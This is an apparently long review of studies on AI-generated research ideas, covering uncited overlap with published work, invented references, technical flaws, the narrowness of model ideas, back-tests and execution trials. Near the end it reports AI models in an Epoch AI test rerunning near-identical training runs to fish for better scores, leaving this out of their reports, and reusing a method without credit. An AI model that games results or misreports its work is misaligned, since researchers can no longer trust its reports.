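Peer reviewers of the study worried that experts who presume plagiarism will find it everywhere. Gupta and Pruthi compared the task to looking for bugs in a program, where people who assume that bugs exist will find more of them and others can then confirm each one. This defence is reasonable because the source papers' authors could reject false alarms. But those authors may like to see their work credited, and the difference between a score of 3 and a score of 4 is less clear than that between a program that works and one that crashes.

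The AI Scientist's developers have argued that many of the uncited overlaps are omissions that human authors also make. This is hard to rule out, because the experts did not check any human proposals in the same way. As a rough substitute, Gupta and Pruthi used a language model to find complaints about copying in old peer reviews from four conferences. The share of papers with serious complaints ranged from 0.8% of 123 papers at one conference to 6.3% of 349 at another.

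These rates are far below 24%, but the comparison is unfair. The old reviewers were not told to look for copying, and Gupta and Pruthi themselves argue that experts miss it unless they are told to look. A better test would run the same search on human proposals, such as the 49 from the 2024 experiment.

The sample was also small and not random. With 12 confirmed cases among 50 documents, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 14 to 37% for the true rate. The paper's first author was one of the 13 experts. Before the main study, he had examined ten of the published examples and scored six of them 4 or 5. If the source authors confirmed all six, those six cases are half of the confirmed total, and the rate among the other 40 documents is 15%.

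Even 15% would be a serious problem for a system promoted for its novel ideas, and missed sources may explain part of its lead in the blind ratings. The size of this effect depends on how often the human ideas also overlapped with published work, and on how much has changed since the model behind the system came out in 2024.

### Invented references

Models also cite work that does not exist. In the largest audit of this problem, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million finished papers. The papers came from three preprint sites (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. A program looked up each reference's title in two large indexes of academic work and then, if necessary, in Google Scholar.

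Some real titles have no match because indexes have gaps and programs misread references. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how many titles had no match before language models came into wide use, and attributed only the increase since then to hallucination. They estimated that by August 2025, models had invented 0.39% of the references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly hosts social science and law papers. This comes to about 147,000 invented references for the whole of 2025.

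The rates were still rising when the data ended, even though models had become better at reasoning and searching. Peer review does not reliably catch invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one at three language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference.

Audits like these can be badly wrong. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 surveys about language models could not be traced. İlter withdrew the figure in November, after a question from a reader, in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The first program had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the text after them, and it had counted the failed lookups as hallucinations. A new audit used the original source files and checked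 doubtful cases by hand. It found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 13 was among the 939 citations that the first audit had flagged.

Nine of the 13 references mixed real and false details. One had the correct identifier for a paper on Self-Refine, a method in which a model revises its own answers, but its authors were invented and its title was altered. A program that only checks whether an identifier exists would accept this reference. Another survey credited Scideator, a system for generating research ideas, to "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa".

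İlter found 11 of the 13 invented references in two papers, whereas Zhao and colleagues found them spread thinly across many. Zhao and colleagues' larger audit is better evidence of how invented references are distributed, since İlter's 50 surveys are too few to show this. They also subtracted earlier error rates, which avoids the mistake that produced the 17% figure, as long as those errors did not become more common over time.

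Rates for finished papers are only indirect evidence about research ideas, because human authors probably chose most of the references and removed some of the false ones that a model suggested. The rates can be much higher when people don't choose or check the references. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of their references. But *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) points out that such experiments explicitly ask for citations, so they don't show how often a model adds a false one unprompted. A system that retrieves papers before it writes may invent far fewer references than a model working from memory.

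None of these audits checks whether a real paper supports the claim attached to it. Zhao and colleagues consider citations that don't support their claims more common than invented titles and harder to detect. Such errors also matter more for a research idea, because a wrong assumption about a dataset can ruin a project even if every reference is real.

### Faults that a reference check would miss

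Chen and Zhang describe several such errors in ideas from their own system. The system starts from a published paper and its references, plans further literature searches, and has several copies of a model revise the ideas over three rounds. Each copy is given the research background of one of that published paper's authors. The main experiments used DeepSeek-V3, first released in 2024.

One idea contradicts itself. It uses Llama 2, a language model from Meta, as its base, but its central mechanism needs an encoder to summarize the input, and Llama 2 does not have one. Anyone implementing the method would have to redesign that mechanism or choose another model.

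Another idea includes the claim that users can get reasonable predictions about a future period simply by entering a future date. The proposal includes no training for forecasting and no explanation of why a date would be enough to predict anything outside the data. According to Chen and Zhang, neither the retrieved papers nor the proposed mechanism justifies the claim.

A proposal for learning new tasks without forgetting old ones combines parts that each resemble existing research but do not connect. The method would group a model's internal activity into "concepts", link the concepts in a graph, and use the graph to choose which old examples the model should practise again. The proposal does not explain how to turn internal activity into stable, meaningful concepts, although the graph and the choice of examples both depend on them.

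A proposal for monitoring industrial machines combines seven components and requirements, including physical laws built into the model, memory of past examples and the ability to run on small devices. Several of these are difficult research problems on their own, but the plan combines them before testing any one separately.

Chen and Zhang chose these examples from ideas that had scored too low for their main comparison, so we can't use them to estimate how common each fault is. The examples show how an idea can sound convincing and still have a basic technical flaw. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that their measures of novelty, diversity and quality may miss such flaws.

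They also traced the technical terms in one idea to see how much came from the literature. After the first round, the idea contained 51 technical terms, such as names of methods, tasks and datasets. Nine appeared in the retrieved papers, six came from the previous version of the idea, and the model had added the other 36. By the third round, 47 of 60 terms came from the previous version and only three from newly retrieved papers. Over the same rounds, a proposal about programs that share confidence scores turned into one about drone swarms for disaster response.

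This was a single example, and counting terms is a crude measure of grounding because a paper can influence an idea without contributing any vocabulary. But the example shows that a system can search the literature in every round and still build mainly on its own earlier text.

### A system that has to show its sources

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchStudio-Idea*, try to prevent unsupported claims by controlling what a model can use at each step. Their main tool, IdeaSpark, takes a research topic and produces one proposal:

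1. The system searches four literature databases for papers from the past two years and downloads the full text of the most relevant ones. The next step cannot begin without these files.
2. A model compares the papers and identifies one gap that none of them closes. It may add older methods from memory, but the system labels them as background that the model cannot cite.
3. The model picks from 15 research strategies, which the team derived from 1,947 conference papers, and drafts an idea to close the gap. The draft must include a computing budget and a prediction that could prove the idea wrong. If it predicts a specific number, the model has to compare this with results from papers that used the same setting.
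4. The system searches again, this time for papers that already use the proposed mechanism. The model checks the draft against these papers and against typical faults of rejected papers, then approves it, revises it or abandons it.
5. The model expands the draft into a full proposal. If a step needs an important detail that the model could only guess, the system records it as an open decision for the researcher.

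Every important claim should therefore either trace back to a retrieved paper or be marked as coming from the model. If the topic is too broad or the search finds too few relevant papers, the run stops after the second step and returns an explanation instead of a research idea. It also stops if the model abandons the draft in the fourth step.

Ordinary programs enforce some of these rules. For example, they check that the required files exist and that the budget and prediction are worded identically in the draft and the final version. They can't check whether a statement is true or whether a paper supports it, so the model still has to judge that.

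Zhao, Huang and colleagues had LLM judges compare the overall quality of ideas on 100 topics from recent conference papers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.87 out of 4 with IdeaSpark and 2.56 with a single prompt. A simpler workflow that Opus had written itself, which also searched the web, scored 2.57. No human experts took part. The team did not measure whether IdeaSpark reduces false claims or test it without its rules for tracing claims, so the effect of those rules is unknown.

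The team also removed the notes about open decisions before scoring, because no other system produced them. In a trial with five topics, leaving the notes in had lowered IdeaSpark's ranking by about one place. Such judges may therefore favor proposals that leave their gaps unstated, which would be a problem for anyone using them to train or select models.

A separate judge searched for earlier work and compared it with each idea on four points: the problem, the mechanism, the main insight and the area of application. It found a paper that matched on at least three points in 62% of judgements for Opus with a single prompt, 20% for the simpler workflow and 18% for IdeaSpark. This suggests that ideas from newer models that don't search still often overlap with published work, and that searching reduces the overlap, although a match on three points is weaker than the copying the human experts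 found.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also given a single prompt, produced ideas with such a match only 1% of the time, but its ideas ranked last in quality on every topic. They were too vague to closely resemble any earlier paper, which supports the suspicion that vague ideas can seem novel.

One of IdeaSpark's sample proposals, on training models to reason over long documents, has an error that no literature search would catch. The existing method gives each attempt a single score and applies it equally to every token. The proposal shifts this credit towards the few passages that decide the answer, supposedly without changing the total credit.

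The proposal's formula does change the total credit. Suppose an attempt has 1,000 tokens with a credit of 1 each, divided into a decisive passage of 100 tokens and a remainder of 900. If the decisive passage gets 90% of the weight, the formula gives each of its tokens a credit of 1.8 and each of the others 0.2. The total drops from 1,000 to 360 because the formula preserves the average across passages, while the training averages across tokens. The mistake is probably easy to fix, and the idea might still work, but the proposal had passed all of the system's checks and the quality judge had ranked it first.

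## Comparing large sets of ideas with what researchers went on to publish

An expert who checks one idea can find a false claim or a copied method, but can't tell whether the model would have proposed much the same thing for a different problem. For example, it can be reasonable to combine two methods because nobody has tried them together, but a model that proposes this for half of the problems it receives is probably following a habit. Reviewers who see the ideas one at a time can easily miss this kind of shallowness.

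Research on other creative tasks had already found signs of this. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares human and model ideas in five datasets from earlier studies, including business ideas and new uses for everyday objects. In all five, the ideas from GPT-3 or GPT-4 were more similar to one another than the human ideas were.

### The same papers, different kinds of ideas

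In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan started from 11,683 published papers. About half came from three machine learning conferences and half from Nature Communications, which covers many natural sciences. A language model summarized each paper's central idea as a motivation and a method, and picked out the earlier studies behind it. It was told to leave out any studies the authors could have done without. Nine other models then each proposed one new idea for each set of earlier studies.

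OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini then sorted all the ideas, human and machine, in two ways. One label describes the opening, or what makes a new study worth doing. The table gives the seven openings and how often DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 Chinese model, used each:

| Opening | What makes the study worth doing | Share of the model's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Existing lines of work are disconnected. | 52.2% |
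| Explanation gap | Nobody knows why something works, fails or varies. | 26.2% |
| Failure or risk | Existing methods are unreliable, biased or unsafe. | 9.5% |
| Evidence gap | The field lacks a way to measure, test or compare something. | 4.7% |
| Puzzle | Findings conflict, or a result is surprising. | 3.3% |
| Scope mismatch | Earlier work relies on narrow or unrealistic assumptions. | 2.6% |
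| Resource bottleneck | Cost, data or computing power holds back progress. | 1.6% |

The other label describes the main contribution, such as a formal theory, a systematic measurement, a new tool or a synthesis of separate lines of work.

Of the human ideas, 12.1% started from a bridge, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the ideas from each of the nine models. Synthesis was the main contribution in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas. When Chen, Zhao and Cohan reduced each idea to a single sentence, the main verb was "integrate" in 2.35% of the human ideas and 34.2% of the ideas from two of the models. The verb was "replace" about ten times as often in the human ideas as in those two models' ideas, for example when researchers proposed replacing a component that keeps failing.

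The ideas from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the clearest example of a narrow set made up of respectable ideas. GPT-5.4-mini rated Claude's ideas as slightly more specific and less generic than the human ones, but about 47% of Claude's ideas started from a bridge.

Part of the gap may come from the task. The prompt described the model as "skilled at synthesizing ideas from existing literature", which seems to invite combining ideas. More neutral wording lowered the share of bridges from 50% to 45% for one model but raised it from 52% to 55% for another. Summaries of the full papers, used instead of abstracts, raised the share for both. But every version of the task supplied a handful of papers and required one idea based only on them. The human authors didn't start from such a list, because it was reconstructed from their finished paper. A model that started from a failed experiment might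 propose bridges less often.

### Putting a number on narrowness

Normalized entropy measures how evenly a set of ideas is spread over the available labels. If a share p of the ideas has a given label, and there are n labels, the formula is

H = −(sum of p · log₂ p over all labels) / log₂ n

Normalized entropy is 1 when every label is equally common and 0 when all ideas have the same label. With four labels at 25% each, every label contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. These add up to 2, and dividing by log₂ 4 = 2 gives 1. If one label has 70% of the ideas and the other three have 10% each, the sum is about 0.36 + 3 × 0.332 = 1.36, and dividing by 2 gives 0.68.

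For openings, meaning the reasons given for doing a study, the human ideas scored 0.926 and the models scored between 0.550 and 0.758. The shares in the table give a score of 0.683. For contributions, meaning what the ideas proposed to do, the human ideas scored 0.920 and the models scored between 0.723 and 0.879. The models' ideas were therefore narrower than the human ideas mainly in their openings, and less so in their contributions.

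Entropy doesn't depend on which labels are common, so a set dominated by puzzles could score the same as one dominated by bridges. Chen, Zhao and Cohan therefore also calculated what share of a model's ideas would need a different label to match the human mix. Even for the closest model, 35% of openings and 21% of contributions would need to change.

### Published papers have passed a filter

The researchers had questioned their ideas, worked on them for months and got them through peer review, while the models' ideas were first attempts. If researchers also think of bridging ideas constantly but drop them or fail to publish them, the comparison exaggerates the difference between human and machine thinking.

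The study can't test this directly because it includes no rejected papers or abandoned ideas. But if researchers' first ideas were bridges as often as the models' were, other ideas would need to be roughly 6 to 13 times as likely to reach publication to bring the share of bridges down to 12.1%. Peer review alone probably doesn't favor other ideas that strongly. Researchers dropping ideas before submission might account for more of the difference. So might revision, since a project that began by combining two methods can end up as a paper about fixing a particular failure. Classifying unselected human ideas in the same way would be a better test.

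Another approach to the objection is to test whether filtering broadens what models come up with. *Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei et al., 2026) gave seven models the earlier literature cited by each of 643 papers and had them make five guesses at the paper's idea. An LLM judge accepted between 3.4 and 15.0% of the guesses, depending on the model and the field. In a second setup, the four best models reviewed one another's guesses, and a tournament selected five out of twenty. The average acceptance rate across six fields rose to 36.0%.

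However, the share of papers with at least one accepted guess rose only from 55.1% to 57.1%. The filter mostly added correct guesses about papers whose ideas a single model could already guess. The selected guesses were also twice as long, which may have made them easier to match. Filtering can improve a model's average idea, but this experiment gives little reason to expect it to widen the range of ideas.

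Models may also depart from published research because they see good directions that researchers have overlooked. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility using more than 90,000 model-generated proposals in four areas of computer science. The models could search only literature from before 2026, and a judge compared their proposals with papers from January to August 2026. It compared the problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution separately, and rarer kinds of match counted for more. On this measure, the proposals matched the new papers only 18% as well as the new papers matched one another. Using up to 17 times as many proposals did not come close to closing the gap.

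Eleven reviewers then rated 96 proposals and 96 of the new papers without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, expected success averaged about 70 for the papers, 54 for proposals that matched a paper, and 47 for proposals that matched none. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions, not missed opportunities.

The evidence for this is modest. Reviewers read the papers' abstracts, which usually report that the method worked, and this gives papers an unfair advantage on expected success. Reviewers also correctly guessed that the text came from AI in 86% of their reviews of proposals. These problems don't explain the difference between matched and unmatched proposals, but there were only 48 of each, and their overall ratings were almost the same (39 and 38).

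### Back-tests and what the model already knows

Researchers can back-test a model's ideas by giving the model only the literature up to some date, then checking whether its ideas resemble what people published afterwards. This avoids relying on a reviewer's taste, but it rewards conformity because a good idea that nobody pursued counts as a miss.

The main hazard is that the model's training data may include the later papers, and restricting its literature search doesn't prevent this. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) restricted the search to papers from before June 2023 but used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data runs to December 2023. That data could therefore include half a year of the papers the model's ideas were meant to anticipate. This makes the test less reliable, although Jiang describes the six months between the dates as a safety margin.

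One success that Jiang highlights is an idea for controlling image generators through a small add-on module. Jiang matches it to *IP-Adapter*, a heavily cited paper that proposes an add-on for prompting such generators with images. *IP-Adapter* appeared in August 2023, inside the six-month gap, so the example can't count as a prediction, though the model may have reached the idea on its own.

Newer back-tests handle leakage better. Zhong and colleagues included two models trained before 2026, and these matched the new papers better than four later models did (26% of the human level, compared with 14%), so leakage is unlikely to have produced their results. Chen, Fei and colleagues analysed the 236 papers that became public after their models' latest training date. For these papers, 31.1% of selected guesses were accepted, which is lower than the overall 36.0% but still more than twice the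 best single model's rate. The drop might reflect some memorization or just a different mix of papers.

### Judged novelty and later impact

Jiang wanted to find out whether judges' scores predict an idea's later impact. A language model wrote 100 ideas using retrieved papers and 100 from a topic name alone. A program compared each idea with 27,589 AI papers from June 2023 to December 2025 and counted a match when their text similarity score was at least 0.96. Each matching paper earned up to 0.6 points for citations and 0.4 for appearing at a leading conference, and the idea received the score of its best match.

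| | With retrieved papers | Topic name only |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas with at least one match | 81% | 42% |
| Average impact score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Overall score from an LLM judge (1–10) | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| Correlation of judged novelty with impact score | −0.29 | −0.14 (not significant) |

The LLM judge rated two groups almost the same, even though the back-test separated them clearly. Among the ideas written with retrieved papers, those the judge rated more novel tended to have lower impact scores. Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that merely sound new.

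That may be true, but an idea unlike existing work will also resemble fewer later papers, so the method builds in some negative correlation. The impact score is also rougher than it looks. The median for ideas written with retrieved papers was 0.403, barely above what a paper gets just for appearing at a leading conference. The score seems to depend mostly on whether an idea resembles any such paper, which is more likely on crowded topics. The results are a good reason to distrust a judge's novelty scores, but they are much weaker evidence about which ideas would have mattered.

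### How much help a model needs

A back-test usually records only whether an idea matched. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) instead measures how much information a model needs to reach a particular future idea. In a test similar to Twenty Questions, the model writes multiple-choice questions about the hidden idea and assigns a probability to each answer. A second model, which has access to the paper, then picks the right answer. An answer with probability p counts as −log₂ p bits, so answers that were assigned lower probabilities add more bits.

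Suppose the model gave the correct answers to three questions probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Specifying these answers takes 1, 2 and 3 bits, or 6 in total. If the model had instead sampled its own answers, it would have given all three correct answers with probability 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64, which is 2⁻⁶. In general, if the answers take K bits to specify, the model would reach the idea unaided with a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ.

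The targets were 87 papers that had topped a daily list on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and research, between May and early September 2026. Wen and colleagues screened out papers that any of the tested models could recall from the title alone. To succeed, a model had to recover the paper's central object and its defining mechanism, as judged by another LLM. These were the median costs:

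| Model | Median cost in bits |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.6 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 102.4 |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Astra combined | 55.8 |

In a sample run, the target was a shared library of skills for AI agents. The model needed 11.9 bits to find the research field and 32.8 to reach a reusable skill library. At 48.2 bits it had a shared hub where an LLM checks contributions, but it still lacked the paper's organizing principle, a map of how the skills relate to one another. The run finished at 64.1 bits.

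Most of the help was for missing concepts like this one. In Opus 5's successful runs, keywords accounted for an average of 44 of the 72 bits of help. For about a fifth of the keywords, none of the model's suggestions was right, and it had to work out the first two letters before trying again. Zhong and colleagues found something similar. Their models' ideas matched the problems and motivations of the new papers far more often than the approaches.

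A score of 69.9 bits corresponds to a probability of about one in 10²¹. Wen and colleagues warn that this concerns one particular idea, and a model that is very unlikely to produce that idea may still produce other good ones. No human researcher took the test, so nobody knows how many bits a specialist would need. The measure is more useful for comparing models, where a score 10 bits lower means the guaranteed minimum probability is about a thousand times higher. In a preliminary test that required only the right research direction, the median fell from 100.6 bits for GLM 5.2 to 53.4 for GLM 5.3. The two share a base model, so later training can make a large difference.

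### Ideas aimed at high impact

If a program could predict which papers will have an impact, it could also select ideas. *MIRAI* describes a model that estimates a paper's future citations from its title, abstract and date. Its developers, Li and Jacobson, trained a version on data available by 2021 and tested it on papers from early 2021. The rank correlation between predicted and actual citations over five years was 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. For a measure that gives more weight to citations from influential papers, it was 0.47.

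Li and Jacobson generated ideas by pairing an influential older paper with a recent one that the predictor rated highly. Claude Haiku 4.5 combined each pair into a new title and abstract, and the predictor chose the best of 32 such proposals. GPT-5.4 then compared the predictor's choices with proposals from two alternative methods in 300 trials. The first alternative was a single proposal made without any selection. GPT-5.4 preferred the predictor's choice in 48.3% of trials and the unselected proposal in 36.0%. In the second, Haiku itself chose the recent papers and the final proposal. GPT-5.4 preferred Haiku's choice in 62.0% of trials and the predictor's in only 22.0%.

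This defeat doesn't show that the predictor chose worse ideas, because two language models may favor the same kinds of ideas, and Jiang's results suggest that such a judge predicts later impact poorly. The real test will be how often people cite similar work over the coming years. The system also generates every idea by combining two papers. Li and Jacobson chose this because they think impactful research most often comes from combining established work with a recent development, but it limits the system to an approach that models already overuse.

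### Does reasoning widen the range?

The narrowness of the models' ideas seems to conflict with the survey by Bao and colleagues, in which reasoning models' hypotheses were about as diverse as human authors'. But when Chen, Zhao and Cohan switched on extended reasoning in two of their models, the ideas became less diverse. The share of bridges rose from 49.7 to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and from 52.2 to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* also reports that reasoning reduced diversity in three of four models from 2026, though the average drop was small.

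The two studies set different tasks. Bao and colleagues gave each model a specific question and asked for possible answers, so the human author had already identified the research gap. Chen, Zhao and Cohan had the model choose the gap, and its ideas varied least in that choice. A model could be good at producing varied answers to a given question and still keep proposing studies for the same reason.

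The measures differed too. Bao and colleagues compared the meaning of texts, while Chen, Zhao and Cohan compared types of research move. A plan to integrate climate models with satellite images and a plan to integrate protein data with medical records have very different meanings, but both are the same type of move, a bridge. A set of ideas can therefore look diverse on the first measure and repetitive on the second.

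The choice of models may also matter. The reasoning models in the survey differed from the ordinary ones in many ways besides reasoning. Switching reasoning on and off in the same model isolates its effect better, but Chen, Zhao and Cohan did this with only two models, neither among the strongest available.

The difference in fields explains less. Bao and colleagues left out computer science, where the excess of bridges was largest, but reasoning also increased the share of bridges in the Nature Communications half of the other study. But in that half it also made the mix of contributions slightly more even, raising normalized entropy from 0.635 to 0.657 for one model and from 0.652 to 0.680 for the other. In the natural sciences, reasoning may therefore broaden the types of contribution a model proposes while narrowing its reasons for proposing them. Sorting the survey's hypotheses into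 the same seven types of contribution would test this directly.

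## What happens when the ideas are carried out

A proposal can be original and well written and still describe a method that doesn't work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested 43 ideas from the 2024 ratings study by paying researchers to carry them out. The model had written 24 of them and people had written 19. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2026, but the model was still Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

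### Three months for each idea

Each participant named the topics they wanted to work on and received a random idea on one of them, without learning who or what had written it. Random assignment kept them from picking the ideas that looked best. They had three months, earned $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, and could later publish the project as their own. They spent about 100 hours on average and handed in their code with a paper of at least four pages.

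The people carrying out the ideas could change details of the experiments but not the core of the method, and Si and colleagues checked every proposed change. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews, four to five per project.

The reviewers also compared each paper with an outline of the original idea. They rated papers based on human and model ideas about equally faithful to the outline (6.5 and 6.4 out of 10), and the average score for code quality was the same. Participants given a model's idea may have benefited from knowing their topic slightly better, but they may also have been at a disadvantage because they spent 19 fewer hours on it on average.

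Nearly all the ideas were feasible in some form. Of the 66 people who started, 23 dropped out, but only one did so because of the idea. That idea was so vague that the participant had to invent parts of the method, and Si and colleagues excluded the project. This is a favourable test of feasibility, because prompting ideas take few resources to try.

### Scores before and after

The table compares the average scores of the same ideas as proposals and as finished projects, on a scale from 1 to 10:

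| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell 1.0 to 1.8 points more than scores for the human ideas on all four criteria. These differences are statistically significant even when each idea counts as only one data point. Comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes much of the variation between strong and weak ideas, so 43 projects are enough to detect the effect.

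The final ranking is less certain. Human ideas scored higher on every criterion, and if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point, the difference is significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score. If each idea counts once, none of the differences is significant. The second analysis is safer because all the reviews of a project depend on the same idea, participant and results. We can conclude that the model's early lead disappeared, but not that the human ideas were better.

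Neither the human ideas nor the model ideas did well. On the review form, an overall score of 4 means a major conference would reject the paper, and 3 means a clear rejection. For effectiveness, 3 means the method is mostly on a par with existing ones, and 5 means mixed results. The average human idea came close to 5 on effectiveness, and the average model idea scored somewhat lower.

Scores varied widely between individual ideas. Among eight randomly selected projects that Si and colleagues published, the three human ideas had overall scores from 3.0 to 5.3, and the model's five had scores from 2.3 to 5.0. The highest-scoring was a human plan to make a language model behave as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge, without retraining it. One copy of a model checks whether a question touches the forbidden topic, a second answers harmless questions, a third deflects the rest, and a fourth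 reviews the answer before the user sees it.

The proposal specified a test of about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on which lower accuracy would mean better forgetting. In the finished project, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 70.9% to 26.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on a general test fell only from 61.3% to 58.4%, so the system kept most of its other knowledge. Even this project scored just below the acceptance threshold.

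### What the participants had to change

The participants might have weakened the model's ideas by changing them. They made an average of 3.1 changes to each of the model's ideas and 2.9 to each human idea, all to the experiments and not to the method. They changed both metrics (13 changes compared with 5) and datasets (18 compared with 11) more often in the model's ideas. But they had to fill in missing prompt details more often for the human ideas (13 times compared with 7), so the model's plans were not vaguer in every respect.

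Some of the changes fixed parts of ideas that were poorly grounded. One of the model's ideas called for ethical dilemmas from a dataset that, according to the participant, did not exist. Another included a comparison with a technique that requires access to a model's internals, which researchers usually don't have for commercial models. The final scores are for the repaired versions, so they may overstate how good the original ideas were. Human ideas needed repairs too. One was built around an older type of language model, which the participant replaced.

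To save time and money, participants replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one in six of the model's ideas and none of the human ones. This could affect a project such as "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", which was meant to adapt a model's output to different cultures. The proposal included a study in which native speakers and cultural experts would rate the results. One reviewer thought this study "could be a major contribution of this work", and Si and colleagues consider it a major reason for the idea's high excitement scores.

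The participant who carried out the idea had to drop two of the proposed datasets because they lacked the information about language and social background that the experiments needed. The participant then replaced the human raters with an LLM judge because human evaluation was too expensive, although it had given the proposal much of its appeal. A reviewer of the finished paper saw the switch as a weakness, because without human ratings it was hard to tell whether the output suited different cultures better or the judge was reacting to something else.

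However, these six ideas don't explain the overall result. Without them, the model's ideas fall by an average of 1.92 points on effectiveness instead of 1.88, and the falls on the other three criteria are also slightly larger.

### Faults that appear with the results

The larger cause seems to be that reviewers of a finished project have more to judge. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One found an idea exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Nearly all reviewers of the finished projects discussed the results, and their scores often depended on them. For example, one reviewer gave "Empathetic Cascading Networks" a low overall score because it was not much better than a basic prompt for empathy.

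The experiments also led reviewers to notice missing comparisons with established methods, high computing costs and metrics that differed from those in earlier work. They had raised hardly any of these weaknesses when they read the proposals.

This explains why the early scores were unreliable, but not why they were too high mainly for the model's ideas. Reviewing changed in the same way for the human ideas, but they kept their scores on three of the four criteria. One plausible reason is that reviewers gave unfamiliar methods the benefit of the doubt, while the human writers had stayed close to methods that already worked.

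The fall in the AI ideas' novelty score needs a separate explanation, because a disappointing result doesn't make a method less new. Part of the reason may be that some proposals were vague, and a full paper is easier to compare with earlier work. Reviewers of the finished projects could also count more recent papers as existing work, but this was also true for the human ideas, and their novelty score hardly changed.

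### Would high scores have fallen anyway?

Part of any unusually high score is luck, so ideas that score high the first time tend to score lower the second time, even if they haven't changed. This effect, called regression to the mean, could have been large in the trial, because an idea's first score was a poor predictor of its final one. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 among the model's ideas and 0.02 among the human ones. For excitement, it was negative among the model's ideas (−0.32), though with only 24 ideas this could be chance.

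The ideas in the trial also differed slightly from the sets they came from. The model's ideas averaged about 5.5 for expected effectiveness in the full ratings study, but the 24 in the trial had averaged 6.0. The human ideas averaged 5.1 in the full study, but the 19 in the trial had averaged 4.8. If these differences were pure luck, the model's ideas would be expected to lose about 0.5 points and the human ideas to gain about 0.3 without any real change. That would account for 0.8 points of the 1.8-point gap between the two groups' changes in effectiveness, leaving about one point that could be due to execution.

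By the same calculation, regression to the mean accounts for none of the gap in novelty. Both groups of ideas in the trial started within 0.1 points of the average for their full set, yet the model's ideas lost a full point while the human ideas lost almost none. Regression to the mean probably exaggerates the gap on some criteria, but it can't be the whole cause.

Other objections are harder to answer with the same data. With about 20 projects per group, a few unusually good or bad participants could shift the averages. All the ideas were about prompting, and ideas that need a laboratory or a large training run might fail more often, or for different reasons. A newer model might propose ideas that hold up better when carried out. Tests from 2026 use newer models, but those models carry out their own ideas, so a poor result can come from a bad idea or bad execution.

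### Matching a method the model had not seen

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports such a test by the research group Epoch AI. The test was based on a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper, each had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing method. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access. Any technique that achieved a similar improvement to the paper's would do, whereas a back-test would have required the models to guess the paper's own idea.

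Neither model's method came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous assessment, Sol's achieved 35% of it, but it also made training much slower, and part of the improvement came from changes outside the scope of the task. After Owen and Bye corrected for both, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

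Both models' reports made the results look better than they were. When the models failed to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs. Scores vary randomly from run to run, so the best of many runs will usually beat a single run of the old method even if the new method is no better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them, so someone has to check how the experiments were run before using the results to judge an idea.

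By the time Epoch AI finished the work, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. They also fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate run, Fable 5 received the text of the paper and still did not match the paper's score.

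The later runs suggest that some of the shortfall in the original test may come from execution. If models can't fully reproduce the gain when they know the method, they could have had a good idea there and implemented it poorly. The original test also compares models with a single paper, whose method researchers chose to publish after it had worked. Owen and Bye do not report how a human team would do with the same computing time and no knowledge of SDPO.

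### Two unpublished questions

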